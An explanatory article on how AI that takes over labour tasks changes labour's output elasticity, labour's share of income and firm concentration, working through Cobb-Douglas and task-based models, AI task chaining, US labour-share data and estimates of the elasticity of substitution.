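# How AI that takes over labour tasks changes labour's output elasticity, the balance of capital and labour in firms, and firm concentration

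## What labour's output elasticity is and how it relates to labour's share

The output elasticity of labour is the percentage change in a firm's output when the firm uses one per cent more labour and nothing else changes. It measures how heavily production depends on workers. An elasticity of 0.8 means that one per cent more labour raises output by 0.8 per cent. The elasticity is lower, for example 0.2, when output depends mostly on machines, software and materials.

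Labour's output elasticity matters for artificial intelligence because AI can do tasks that firms used to pay people to do. Economists call moving a task from labour to capital or AI *automation*. A firm that automates should depend less on labour and more on capital, or on AI services, meaning AI that it rents by subscription or by use. If so, labour's share, which is the part of the firm's income that goes to workers, may fall. Industries may also become more concentrated, with a few firms making more of the sales. How much AI lowers the elasticity, and whether that is enough to change the size of firms, is an open question, partly because companies don't report the elasticity in their accounts and economists have to infer it.

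### The production function and its exponents

A production function is a rule that gives the most output a firm can get from any combination of inputs. With labour L and capital K, economists write it as Y = F(K, L). Labour's *marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of labour with capital held fixed, or ∂Y/∂L in the notation of calculus. The output elasticity turns that slope into percentages:

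output elasticity of labour = (∂Y/∂L) × (L/Y)

Labour's output elasticity is the marginal product of labour divided by output per worker. If a workshop's 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week, or ten each, and one more worker would add six, the elasticity is 6/10, or 0.6. The units cancel, so economists can compare a chair-maker's elasticity with a law firm's.

The best-known production function is the Cobb-Douglas form, after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who fitted it to American data in the 1920s and put labour's exponent at about 0.75:

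Y = A × K^a × L^b

Here A stands for efficiency, the output that a firm gets from given quantities of inputs. The marginal product of labour is b × Y/L. Multiplying this by L/Y gives labour's output elasticity, which equals the exponent b at every scale of production and every mix of inputs. If b is 0.6 and the firm takes on ten per cent more labour, output rises by a factor of 1.1^0.6, or about 1.059, which is an increase of 5.9 per cent. The increase is slightly below 6 per cent because an elasticity describes very small changes, and each extra worker adds a little less output than the one before. The gap is wider for large changes, so doubling labour raises output by 52 per cent rather than 60.

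The constant exponent makes the Cobb-Douglas form easy to use but awkward for studying AI, because b stays the same however many machines a firm buys. To let automation change b, economists derive it from the tasks that people and machines do.

*Returns to scale* are the percentage rise in output when all inputs rise by one per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas form they equal the sum of the exponents. If the exponents are 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on labour, the sum is one, and doubling all inputs doubles output. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, the sum is 1.1, and doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2.14, so large firms have lower costs per unit. How a fall in labour's exponent affects the advantages of size therefore depends on what happens to the other exponents.

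The *elasticity of substitution*, which is different from the output elasticity, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas form it is one. When machines become one per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use one per cent more machinery per worker, so the split of spending between the two does not change. Suppose instead that a firm spends 60 per cent of its budget on labour and 40 per cent on machines, and the price of machines halves. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, labour's part of the budget drops to 43 per cent, because the firm replaces many workers with machines. If it is 0.5, labour's part rises to 68 per cent, because cheap machines are of limited use without people to work alongside them. Cheaper AI could therefore raise or lower labour's share.

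For much of the twentieth century, labour's share looked steady enough for economists to assume that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was one. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) recounts that Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, while Robert Solow suspected in 1958 that it "may be an optical illusion".

### Why the elasticity shows up in pay

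Under perfect competition, labour's output elasticity equals labour's share of revenue. A competitive firm can influence neither the price P of its product nor the wage w. It hires until the output of the last worker sells for exactly what that worker costs:

P × (∂Y/∂L) = w

Multiplying both sides by L and dividing by revenue, P × Y, turns the right-hand side into wL/PY, the wage bill as a fraction of revenue, and the left-hand side into (∂Y/∂L) × (L/Y), the output elasticity. In the workshop, suppose a chair sells for 100 dollars and wood is free. The last worker adds six chairs a week, worth 600 dollars, so the weekly wage is 600 dollars. A hundred workers cost 60,000 dollars out of revenue of 100,000 dollars, so labour's share is 60 per cent, which matches the elasticity of 0.6.

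Most firms have some control over their prices, and many have some over wages. The *markup* is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The *markdown* is the revenue an extra worker brings in divided by the wage. Both equal one under perfect competition. A firm that maximises profit expands until the revenue from one more unit equals its marginal cost, which is P divided by the markup. An extra worker therefore brings in (P/markup) × (∂Y/∂L), and the wage is that amount divided by the markdown. Multiplying by L and dividing by revenue, as before, gives the general identity:

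revenue labour share = output elasticity of labour / (markup × markdown)

Technology determines the elasticity, but labour's share also depends on the markup and the markdown. With a higher markup, customers pay more above cost, so wages are a smaller fraction of the firm's revenue. With a higher markdown, the firm pays workers less relative to what one more worker brings in. If the workshop has a markup of 1.2 and a markdown of 1.25, one more chair brings in only 83 dollars, because the firm has to cut its price a little to sell it. The six chairs that one more worker makes bring in 500 dollars, and the markdown reduces the wage to 400. Labour's share is 40 per cent, although the workers make chairs the same way as before.

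Suppose a firm's labour share falls from 60 to 54 per cent. Its elasticity may have dropped from 0.60 to 0.54 because machines took over some of the tasks, or the elasticity may still be 0.60 while the markup has risen from 1 to 1.11. Payroll and sales look the same in both cases, so attributing the fall to automation requires separate evidence on market power. The markdown is also hard to isolate, because researchers often compute it as the remainder after measuring the other terms, and that remainder includes other things, such as the cost of hiring and firing.

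### Revenue and value added

The workshop also has to buy wood. *Gross output* is the value of everything a firm produces. *Value added* is gross output minus the materials and services that the firm buys from other firms. In national statistics, labour's share is mostly pay divided by value added, because adding up gross output across the economy would count the wood twice, once when the sawmill sells it and again in the value of the chair. The identity above uses revenue, so its elasticity is the one for gross output. That elasticity is smaller than the one for value added, because purchased inputs also contribute to gross output.

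With AI the choice between the two makes a real difference, because a firm can either rent the technology or own it. Take a firm with revenue of 100 that replaces 5 of pay with 5 of spending on AI:

| | Before AI | AI rented as a service | AI owned as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Purchased materials and services | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Value added | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Pay | 30 | 25 | 25 |
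| Pay as a share of revenue | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Pay as a share of value added | 60% | 56% | 50% |

Workers lose the same pay in both cases, but labour's share of value added falls by four points when the firm rents the AI and by ten when it buys the machines. The difference arises because the rental payment counts as the AI supplier's value added instead of the firm's. If the supplier had no employees, the two firms together would have a labour share of 50 per cent, the same as if the first firm had bought the machines. Measuring pay against value added only at firms that use AI services can therefore understate the effect on the whole economy.

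### Where the US labour share stands

The official US series for labour's share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The November issue put the share at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Earlier issues had also reported record lows, of 53.7 per cent for the first quarter (published in June) and 52.8 per cent for the second (published in September). The November issue then incorporated new national accounts data and revised the figures from 2021 onwards. Because 53.0 per cent is now the record low, the second-quarter figure must have been revised up to at least that level. A change of a few tenths of a point between quarters is therefore within the range of ordinary revisions, and the Bureau has scheduled another revision for 8 December 2026.

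This number covers only the nonfarm business sector, about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025, although headlines often describe it as workers' share of national income. It excludes farms, general government, non-profit institutions, households and the rental value of owner-occupied homes.

The Bureau also has to decide how much of a self-employed person's income is pay. A driver who owns the car, for example, reports one sum that combines earnings from the driving and from the car. The Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that their income splits between labour and capital as it does elsewhere in the economy. The choice has a substantial effect on labour's measured share. In the 2019 accounts that Karabarbounis reproduces, employees received 11.4 trillion dollars, or 53 per cent of GDP. Labour's share for the same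 year is 62 per cent if the income of the self-employed and net taxes on production are removed from the denominator, which is equivalent to splitting both between labour and capital in the same proportion as the rest of GDP.

According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), Commerce Department data put workers' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, with 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 below half. This figure can be correct without showing a further drop from 53.0, because it covers the whole economy and uses a different denominator.

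Most of the decline in labour's share came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought generative AI to a mass public. A chart by Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the Bureau's series at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. About nine to twelve of the thirteen points lost between 1960 and the latest figure had therefore gone before ChatGPT's release. Karabarbounis, using broader measures, finds a fall of around seven points between the Second World War and 2022.

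The recent quarters are harder to interpret. In a November 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the decline in labour's share began in 2001, quickened after the pandemic and became particularly steep over the previous year (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). That timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but also with other explanations. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the record low largely to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

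Even if AI caused a fall in labour's share, it need not have done so by taking over labour tasks. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the AI boom to speed up the decline partly because data centres absorb investment that would have employed far more people in factories or offices. The national labour share combines all these effects, so it cannot be used on its own to measure how much AI has changed labour's elasticity.

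### From labour's share to the size of firms

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms make most of an industry's sales. Economists usually measure it in one of two ways. The simpler is the combined market share of the largest firms, often the top four. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. The index is close to zero in an industry with a great many tiny firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. In an industry where four firms have 20 per cent of sales each and four have 5 per cent each, the top four hold 80 per cent and the index is 1,700. If the top four's shares were 40, 20, 10 and 10 per cent instead, they would still hold 80 per cent, but the index would be 2,300, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm.

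Concentration does not appear in the identity for labour's share, and a lower elasticity does not by itself make large firms larger. If capital's exponent rises by as much as labour's falls, returns to scale are unchanged and size brings no new advantage. Something else has to favour large firms, such as a fixed cost of automating tasks, like the cost of training a model or reorganising work, which does not grow with output. Concentration can also lower an industry's labour share. That share is an average of firms' shares, weighted by their size, so it falls whenever firms that use little labour win customers from firms that use a lot, even if no firm changes how it works.

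The claim to test therefore has three parts. First, AI takes over tasks that workers did, which lowers labour's output elasticity. Second, this lower elasticity, rather than a higher markup or markdown, reduces labour's share. Third, the same change in technology gives large firms a big enough advantage to measurably raise concentration.

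## Deriving labour's elasticity from the tasks that workers do

In a Cobb-Douglas production function with a fixed exponent, automation cannot change labour's output elasticity or, under competition, its share of income. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, says this made the form too restrictive to explain the fall in labour's share across rich countries since the 1980s. As a remedy, it describes letting the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differ from one. Task models instead make labour's exponent depend on how many tasks people do, so automation lowers it even when the elasticity of substitution is still one.

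Joseph Zeira built an early model of this kind in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a version in 2018 that added new tasks for people. Much of the later work on AI builds on the version in their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*.

### From tasks to an exponent

Making a shirt involves many tasks, including design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing. The model orders all the tasks in production from 0 to 1, starting with those that suit machines best. Machines do the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest, so I is the fraction of tasks that machines do. "Machines" includes software and AI, whether the firm owns or rents them.

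Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Tasks are harder to substitute for each other, since more weaving doesn't make up for a lack of dyeing. The simplest version of the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one. The firm then spends the same amount on every task, whatever each one costs, and its output is the geometric average of the quantities of each task it does.

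Suppose the firm has capital K and labour L. It spreads the capital evenly over the machines' tasks, so each gets K/I and yields A_K × K/I, where A_K is the productivity of capital in a task. Each of the workers' tasks gets L/(1−I) and yields A_L × L/(1−I), where A_L is the productivity of labour. The geometric average of all the tasks is

Y = (A_K × K / I)^I × (A_L × L / (1−I))^(1−I)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour's exponent, and therefore its output elasticity, is 1 − I. If the chair workshop has ten equally important tasks and machines do four of them, labour's elasticity is 0.6. If a machine also takes over sanding, the elasticity falls to 0.5, because one per cent more labour now raises the amount done of five tasks instead of six and so adds less to output.

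Capital's exponent rises by as much as labour's falls, so returns to scale stay constant. A large workshop therefore gains no advantage over a small one unless automating a task has a fixed cost.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) applies the same unit-elastic model to an economy with two sectors, each with its own I. It holds the productivity of capital constant when I rises, which keeps automation separate from improvements in existing machines. It also treats a rise in I as net of any new tasks that people have gained.

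### Other elasticities between tasks

Economists write the elasticity of substitution between tasks as σ (sigma). In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model it is also the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Let c_L be the cost of doing a unit of a task with labour, which is the wage divided by A_L, and let c_K be the cost of doing it with a machine. When a task becomes one per cent dearer, the firm does σ per cent less of it relative to other tasks, so spending on it changes by 1 − σ per cent. Spending on each task is therefore proportional to its cost raised to the power 1 − σ. Labour's share is the spending on workers' tasks divided by the spending on all tasks:

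s_L = (1−I) × c_L^(1−σ) / [I × c_K^(1−σ) + (1−I) × c_L^(1−σ)]

Under competition this is also labour's output elasticity. When σ is one, every cost term equals one and the formula reduces to 1 − I.

If c_L = 1 and c_K = 0.5, a machine does a task at half the cost of a worker. When σ = 0.5 and machines do 40% of the tasks (I = 0.4), labour's share is 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.71 + 0.6), or 0.68. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks, I rises to 0.5 and labour's share falls to 0.59. The share would fall at any value of σ, because automation moves a task, and the spending on it, from labour to capital.

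AI can also change production without taking tasks from people. The table starts from the same costs, with I at 0.4, and shows labour's elasticity after four different changes.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Automation: machines take over another tenth of all tasks | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Augmentation: workers become twice as productive at their tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
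| Cheaper machines: the cost of tasks already automated halves | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| New tasks: people gain a tenth of all tasks | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Augmentation lowers c_L, as when a lawyer still drafts contracts but takes half the time with an AI assistant. If σ is below one, the firm does only a little more of the task when it becomes cheaper, so it spends less on labour and labour's elasticity falls. If σ is above one, the elasticity rises.

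Cheaper machines can have the opposite effect. If a firm already uses AI for all its translation and the AI's price halves, no worker loses a task, but labour's elasticity rises when σ is below one and falls when it is above. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "deepening of automation", and in their model it has the same effect as a general rise in the productivity of capital.

New tasks for people raise labour's elasticity at every value of σ. In the model, these tasks enter at the top of the line as old machine tasks drop out at the bottom, so the total number of tasks stays the same. Historical examples include the work of nineteenth-century machinists and engineers and twentieth-century database designers.

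Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the available estimates as showing that σ is slightly below one. If so, augmentation and cheaper machines affect labour's elasticity much less than automation and new tasks do. A firm that gives all its workers AI assistants could produce far more while its labour elasticity hardly changes.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

The formula for labour's share treats the wage as fixed, which suits a single firm in a large labour market. When many firms automate, the wage changes too. To find the effect on workers' total pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo write the wage bill as value added multiplied by labour's share. Automation lowers labour's share because machines take over tasks (their *displacement effect*). It also raises value added because firms produce more cheaply, and this increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (their *productivity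 effect*).

Which effect is larger depends on how much cheaper the machine is. In an economy of identical workshops, with σ equal to one and fixed amounts of capital and labour, labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent when machines go from doing four tasks out of ten to five. If, before the change, a machine could do the newly automated task at half the cost of a worker, output rises by 5 per cent and pay per worker falls by 12.5 per cent. If it could do the task at a twelfth of the cost, output rises by 26 per cent and pay rises by almost 5 per cent. Pay stays the same when the machine's cost is about 13 per cent of the worker's.

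Automation that raises productivity only a little is therefore worse for workers than automation that raises it a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so technologies" and give the example of automated customer service, which replaced many people without making the service much cheaper or better. The productivity effect is also larger where labour is scarce and well paid, because replacing it saves more.

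The effect on pay also depends on whether firms can get more machines. In the case where machines cost half as much as workers, if firms can buy as many as they like at an unchanged price, they expand their stock of machines by 72 per cent, and competition for the fixed number of workers raises pay by 15 per cent. Labour's share still falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The same fall in labour's elasticity can therefore accompany a pay cut of an eighth or a pay rise of about a seventh.

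New tasks raise labour's share by giving people more to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. They illustrate it with the mechanisation of American farming. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Over roughly the same period, industry grew and created new factory and clerical jobs, and its labour share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890. Total demand for labour increased, partly because production moved from farming to industry, which was already more labour-intensive.

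Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate these effects for the whole American private sector. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement increased it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. The difference reduced labour demand by a cumulative 10 per cent. Productivity growth also slowed, and the wage bill per person grew by 1.33 per cent a year, down from 2.5 per cent in the earlier period.

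Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share rather than counting tasks directly. From each change, they subtract the part that changes in wages and capital costs can explain, using a σ of 0.8. They treat a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. The method assumes competitive markets, so an industry whose markup rose would appear to have automated. However, they find that the estimates correlate across industries with separate measures of automation and new tasks, so markups are unlikely to account for the whole pattern. The method also misses any automation and new tasks that offset each other within an industry over a five-year period, so both effects may have been larger than estimated.

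### Rising wages with a falling share

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a fall in labour's share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They write the average wage as w = λ × y, where λ is labour's share and y is output per hour of work. Under constant returns to scale, y depends only on capital per hour of work, k, and on the technology, which they index by λ. Taking logarithms gives

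ln w = ln λ + ln y(k, λ)

When λ is lower, workers receive a smaller share of output, but the technology may produce more. The wage is highest where these two effects balance, at λ = −1 / (∂ln y/∂λ). Only k and λ appear in this condition, so the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

Autor and Kausik fit a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They conclude that in all twelve countries labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, they estimate that a one per cent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, say) raises wages by 2.4 per cent. The American share fell by 0.1 per cent a year on average, and they attribute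 about 16 per cent of real wage growth since 1954 to that fall. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 per cent.

The theorem is correct, but these estimates depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik express capital and labour. The Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), which is close to their American estimate of 0.92, shows why. In this case y = A × k^(1−λ), and a one per cent rise in labour's share, λ, changes the wage by 1 − λ × ln k per cent. The value of ln k is larger when k is in dollars than when it is in thousands of dollars.

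The calculated effect of a fall in labour's share on wages depends on the units used for capital and labour, even when the economy is the same. Suppose labour's share is 0.6 and there are 220 dollars of capital for each hour worked in a year, which is roughly what the American estimate implies. Then ln k, the logarithm of capital per hour, is 5.4, and a one per cent fall in the share raises wages by 2.2 per cent. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, capital per hour is 0.22, its logarithm is −1.5, and the same fall in the share lowers wages by 1.9 per cent. If capital is in dollars but labour is in working years of 1,800 hours, wages rise by 6.7 per cent.

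The problem is the efficiency term A. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies A by 1,000^(1−λ), which is harmless if λ is constant. But Autor and Kausik let λ vary while treating A as "independent of other parameters of the model". If A doesn't change with λ when capital is in dollars, it must change with λ when capital is in thousands of dollars. The constant in their regression can't absorb this difference, because the difference varies with λ. They convert yen, pounds and kronor into euros to make the countries comparable, and without that step Japan's ln k would have been 4.9 higher. However, the conversion doesn't justify measuring capital in euros rather than, say, thousands of euros.

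Holding A constant in dollars and hours therefore assumes a particular productivity for a dollar of capital, relative to an hour of labour, in the tasks that machines take over. The twelve-country result and the 16 per cent figure both depend on this assumption. In the task model, the ratio of c_L to c_K takes the place of this assumption, and its units cancel. Whether automation by AI raises average wages depends on that ratio in the tasks that AI takes over, and on how much new capital follows. It may well raise them, as it does in several of the workshop cases, but the aggregate data that Autor and Kausik use do not measure the ratio.

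The broader point, that wages and labour's share can move in opposite directions, doesn't depend on their estimates. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a task model in which knowledge accumulates. In that model, labour's share responds mostly to capital per worker, and wages to the stock of knowledge. Autor and Kausik's argument assumes competition, and they note that a fall in labour's share caused by market power would lower wages directly. They also note that a rise in the average wage can leave some workers worse off.

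### When AI does several tasks in a row

So far, each task has gone to whoever does it more cheaply, regardless of who does the tasks before and after it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, object that work comes in sequences. A data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the drafting, a person has to prepare its input and check its output. If AI fetches the data, analyses it and drafts the report in one go, a person still needs to check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an *AI chain*. (A "step" in their model is what other models call a task.)

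A chain needs less checking but is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed. If one attempt takes t minutes of a person's time and the steps succeed with probabilities q1, q2 and q3, the expected human time is t / (q1 × q2 × q3).

This can overturn the rule that each task goes to whichever of AI or a person costs less. For example, suppose a job has three steps in a row, and checking any piece of AI output takes a person one minute. AI always gets the first and last steps right. It gets the middle step right four times out of five, and a person can do that step by hand in one minute. If the middle step were the whole job, the person should do it, because using AI would take 1.25 minutes of human time on average. But in the three-step job, doing the middle step by hand takes three minutes, including a check of AI's work on each of the other two steps. Having AI do all three steps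 and checking only the final output takes 1.25 minutes on average, so the firm automates the middle step even though a person is better at it.

The order of tasks therefore matters as well as their number. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs in which AI can do half the steps reliably and is poor at the rest. Each step takes five minutes by hand, and checking AI's work takes one minute. With ten steps, the job takes 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps are consecutive, because they then need only one check. The basic task model would give both jobs the same I and the same saving.

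Chains also make automation advance in jumps. In another of their examples, production has a short, skilled step that is hard for AI and a long, unskilled step that is easy for it. They measure AI quality by the chance that the AI completes a step of standard difficulty. Below 0.25, people do everything, at a labour cost of 18 per unit of output. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, AI helps with the easy step and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Beyond 0.77, the firm puts both steps into one chain and the cost falls steeply towards 2. For labour's elasticity, this means that I may barely move for years and then rise quickly, so a small effect so far is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

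Hours worked are a poor guide to labour's share when AI changes who does the work, because hours and the wage bill can move in opposite directions. For example, a step might take five hours for a skilled worker who earns 5 an hour. AI succeeds at it only one time in eight, but a less skilled worker who earns 1 an hour can supervise each one-hour attempt. When the firm switches to AI, expected hours rise from five to eight, while the wage bill for the step falls from 25 to 8.

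Demirer and colleagues look for chains in data on about 18,000 tasks in 872 American occupations. They use conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify which tasks people give to AI, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. Tasks done by AI sit next to each other more often than in 1,000 random reorderings. A task is about 12 percentage points more likely to go to AI for each immediate neighbour that does, or 4 to 6 points once they control for the type of occupation or activity. Among occupations with equal exposure to AI, those whose exposed tasks are more scattered have fewer tasks done by AI, but only under the broader of two definitions of exposure.

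The evidence fits the theory but does not establish that chaining causes the pattern, and Demirer and colleagues do not claim that it does. A language model estimated the order of the tasks, which nobody observed in actual workplaces, and similar tasks may be adjacent for other reasons. The average chain in their data is only 1.45 tasks long, and tasks two places away have little or no effect. Treating tasks as independent was therefore a reasonable approximation for the uses of AI in these conversations. That approximation gets worse as AI gets better at completing long sequences.

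Chaining changes how labour's elasticity is derived more than it changes the formula. Each firm in the model uses inputs in fixed proportions, so one per cent more labour adds nothing to output unless the firm also gets more capital. But firms differ in how well they get AI to work. Demirer and colleagues show that, with the right spread of these differences, the whole economy behaves as if it had a smooth production function with a constant elasticity of substitution between capital, manual labour and the labour of managing AI. The June 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* therefore presents chaining as "a foundation for" the aggregate approach. Demirer and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution is below one and then derive the spread of AI quality across firms that would produce it, so the size of that elasticity has to come from other evidence.

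## Choosing the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour

For a given division of tasks between people and machines, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether cheaper AI raises or lowers labour's share of income. Suppose machines do half of a firm's tasks, and their cost per task falls from half of a worker's to a quarter. By the share formula, labour's share rises from 0.59 to 0.67 if σ is 0.5, but falls from 0.33 to 0.20 if σ is 2.

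When σ is 0.5, halving the price of machine tasks raises their quantity relative to workers' tasks by only 41 per cent, so spending on machines falls from 71 to 50 cents for each dollar paid to workers. When σ is 2, the same price cut quadruples the relative quantity, and spending on machines rises from two dollars to four.

Economists call the first case the *Baumol effect*, after William Baumol, who studied the costs of live performance in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factory goods have become far cheaper to make. People who want both concerts and factory goods therefore spend a growing share of their income on concerts. Similarly, a law firm whose AI searches case files for almost nothing spends most of its budget on the lawyers who argue in court.

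*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes the tasks that stay scarce as weak links: a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) include this in a model of automation and growth by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are in unlimited supply. In the firm above, if machine work became free and σ were 0.5, a unit of output would still cost a quarter of what it costs with labour alone. If σ were 2, the cost would fall to zero because the firm could do without the workers' tasks.

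Cheaper AI also gives firms a reason to automate more tasks, which lowers labour's share at any σ. In the example with σ = 0.5, the Baumol effect disappears if halving the machine's cost also leads the firm to automate another 9 per cent of all tasks.

### Three elasticities with the same name

Economists use "elasticity of substitution" for at least three different numbers. The σ in the share formula is the elasticity *between tasks*, such as searching files and arguing in court.

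The elasticity *between capital and labour in one firm* measures how the firm's ratio of machines to workers responds to their relative price. It equals the elasticity between tasks only if no task moves between workers and machines. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of machines. The firm shifts towards the tasks machines do, raising capital per worker by 5 per cent. If it also automates one more task in every hundred, capital per worker rises by another 4 per cent. A researcher who observes only the firm's total capital and labour would find an elasticity of 0.9.

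*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, without data on individual tasks, estimates of the elasticity from cost data mix substitution within tasks with substitution between them. The mix depends on how the firm organises its work.

The elasticity *in the whole economy* is larger again, because customers move between firms. When wages rise, a firm that relies on machines gains a cost advantage over one that relies on people, and it wins some of the other's sales. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, derive a formula for the simplest case:

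economy-wide elasticity = (1 − χ) × elasticity within firms + χ × elasticity of demand

Here χ measures how much firms differ in their use of capital. It is zero if all firms use the same mix of capital and labour, and one if some use only capital and the rest only labour. The elasticity of demand is the percentage of its sales a firm loses when it raises its price by one per cent.

For example, suppose two chair workshops have equal costs. Capital accounts for 20 per cent of costs in one and 40 per cent in the other, which makes χ about 0.05. If the elasticity within each workshop is 0.4 and the elasticity of demand is 4, the elasticity for the two together is 0.57. A third of it comes from customers who switch workshops. If some firms automate heavily with AI and others hardly at all, χ will rise, and the economy-wide elasticity can increase even if no firm finds it easier to replace workers.

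### Estimates for ordinary capital

Estimating any of these elasticities is difficult because technology changes along with prices. If wages and capital per worker both rise, firms may be responding to the higher wages, or they may be buying machines they would have bought anyway. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that time-series data on output, inputs and marginal products cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers need price differences that are unrelated to technology.

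Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, look for them in differences between countries. They use 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012, and compare the trend in each country's corporate labour share, s, with the trend in the price of investment goods relative to consumer goods:

s/(1 − s) × change in s = constant + (σ − 1) × change in the relative price

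Both changes are percentages. If σ is above one, labour's share should have fallen most where the price of investment goods fell most, and in these data it did. The preferred estimate of σ, which uses the corporate labour share, is about 1.25. The constant absorbs any trend common to all countries, so the estimate doesn't simply reflect the worldwide fall in both series. But with the labour share of the whole economy, the relationship is no longer statistically significant, and Karabarbounis and Neiman cannot rule out a σ of one. They regard the corporate figure as more reliable because it avoids guesses about the income of the self-employed.

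The estimate also assumes that the annual cost of using a machine moves in step with its purchase price. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, object that this cost also depends on interest rates, which in standard growth theory are higher when consumption is growing quickly. As machines get cheaper, consumption grows for some years, so the annual cost of using them falls more slowly than their price. If a researcher's data begin late in this process, they show a flat price and a falling labour share, and the researcher overestimates σ. When Glover and Short add consumption growth, their average estimate is 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from one.

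Oberfield and Raval use much finer data, from the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. They compare plants in the same industry that face different local wages. If σ within a plant is 0.4, a plant in an area where wages are 10 per cent higher uses about 4 per cent more capital per worker, and its payroll is about 6 per cent higher relative to its capital costs. Across the censuses from 1987 to 2007, most plant-level estimates are between 0.3 and 0.5. Including shifts in sales between plants and industries raises the estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole.

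High-wage areas may also have more skilled workers or different technology, which would push the estimate towards one. Oberfield and Raval therefore re-estimate the elasticity using only the wage differences predicted by climate and landscape, or by the growth of local industries outside manufacturing. The estimates stay between about 0.3 and 0.6. Comparing plants within the same firm gives somewhat higher estimates, of 0.55 to 0.65.

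Surveys of the literature also point to a value below one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run US elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. The imprecise estimates tend to be large, which suggests that researchers and journals favour high, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods that Gechert and colleagues consider best lowers it to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6.

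The two surveys disagree about why results vary. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation to assumptions about technical change, while Gechert and colleagues find that these assumptions have little systematic effect. They find higher estimates when researchers compare countries instead of industries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman do, and when researchers ignore the information in firms' choice of capital.

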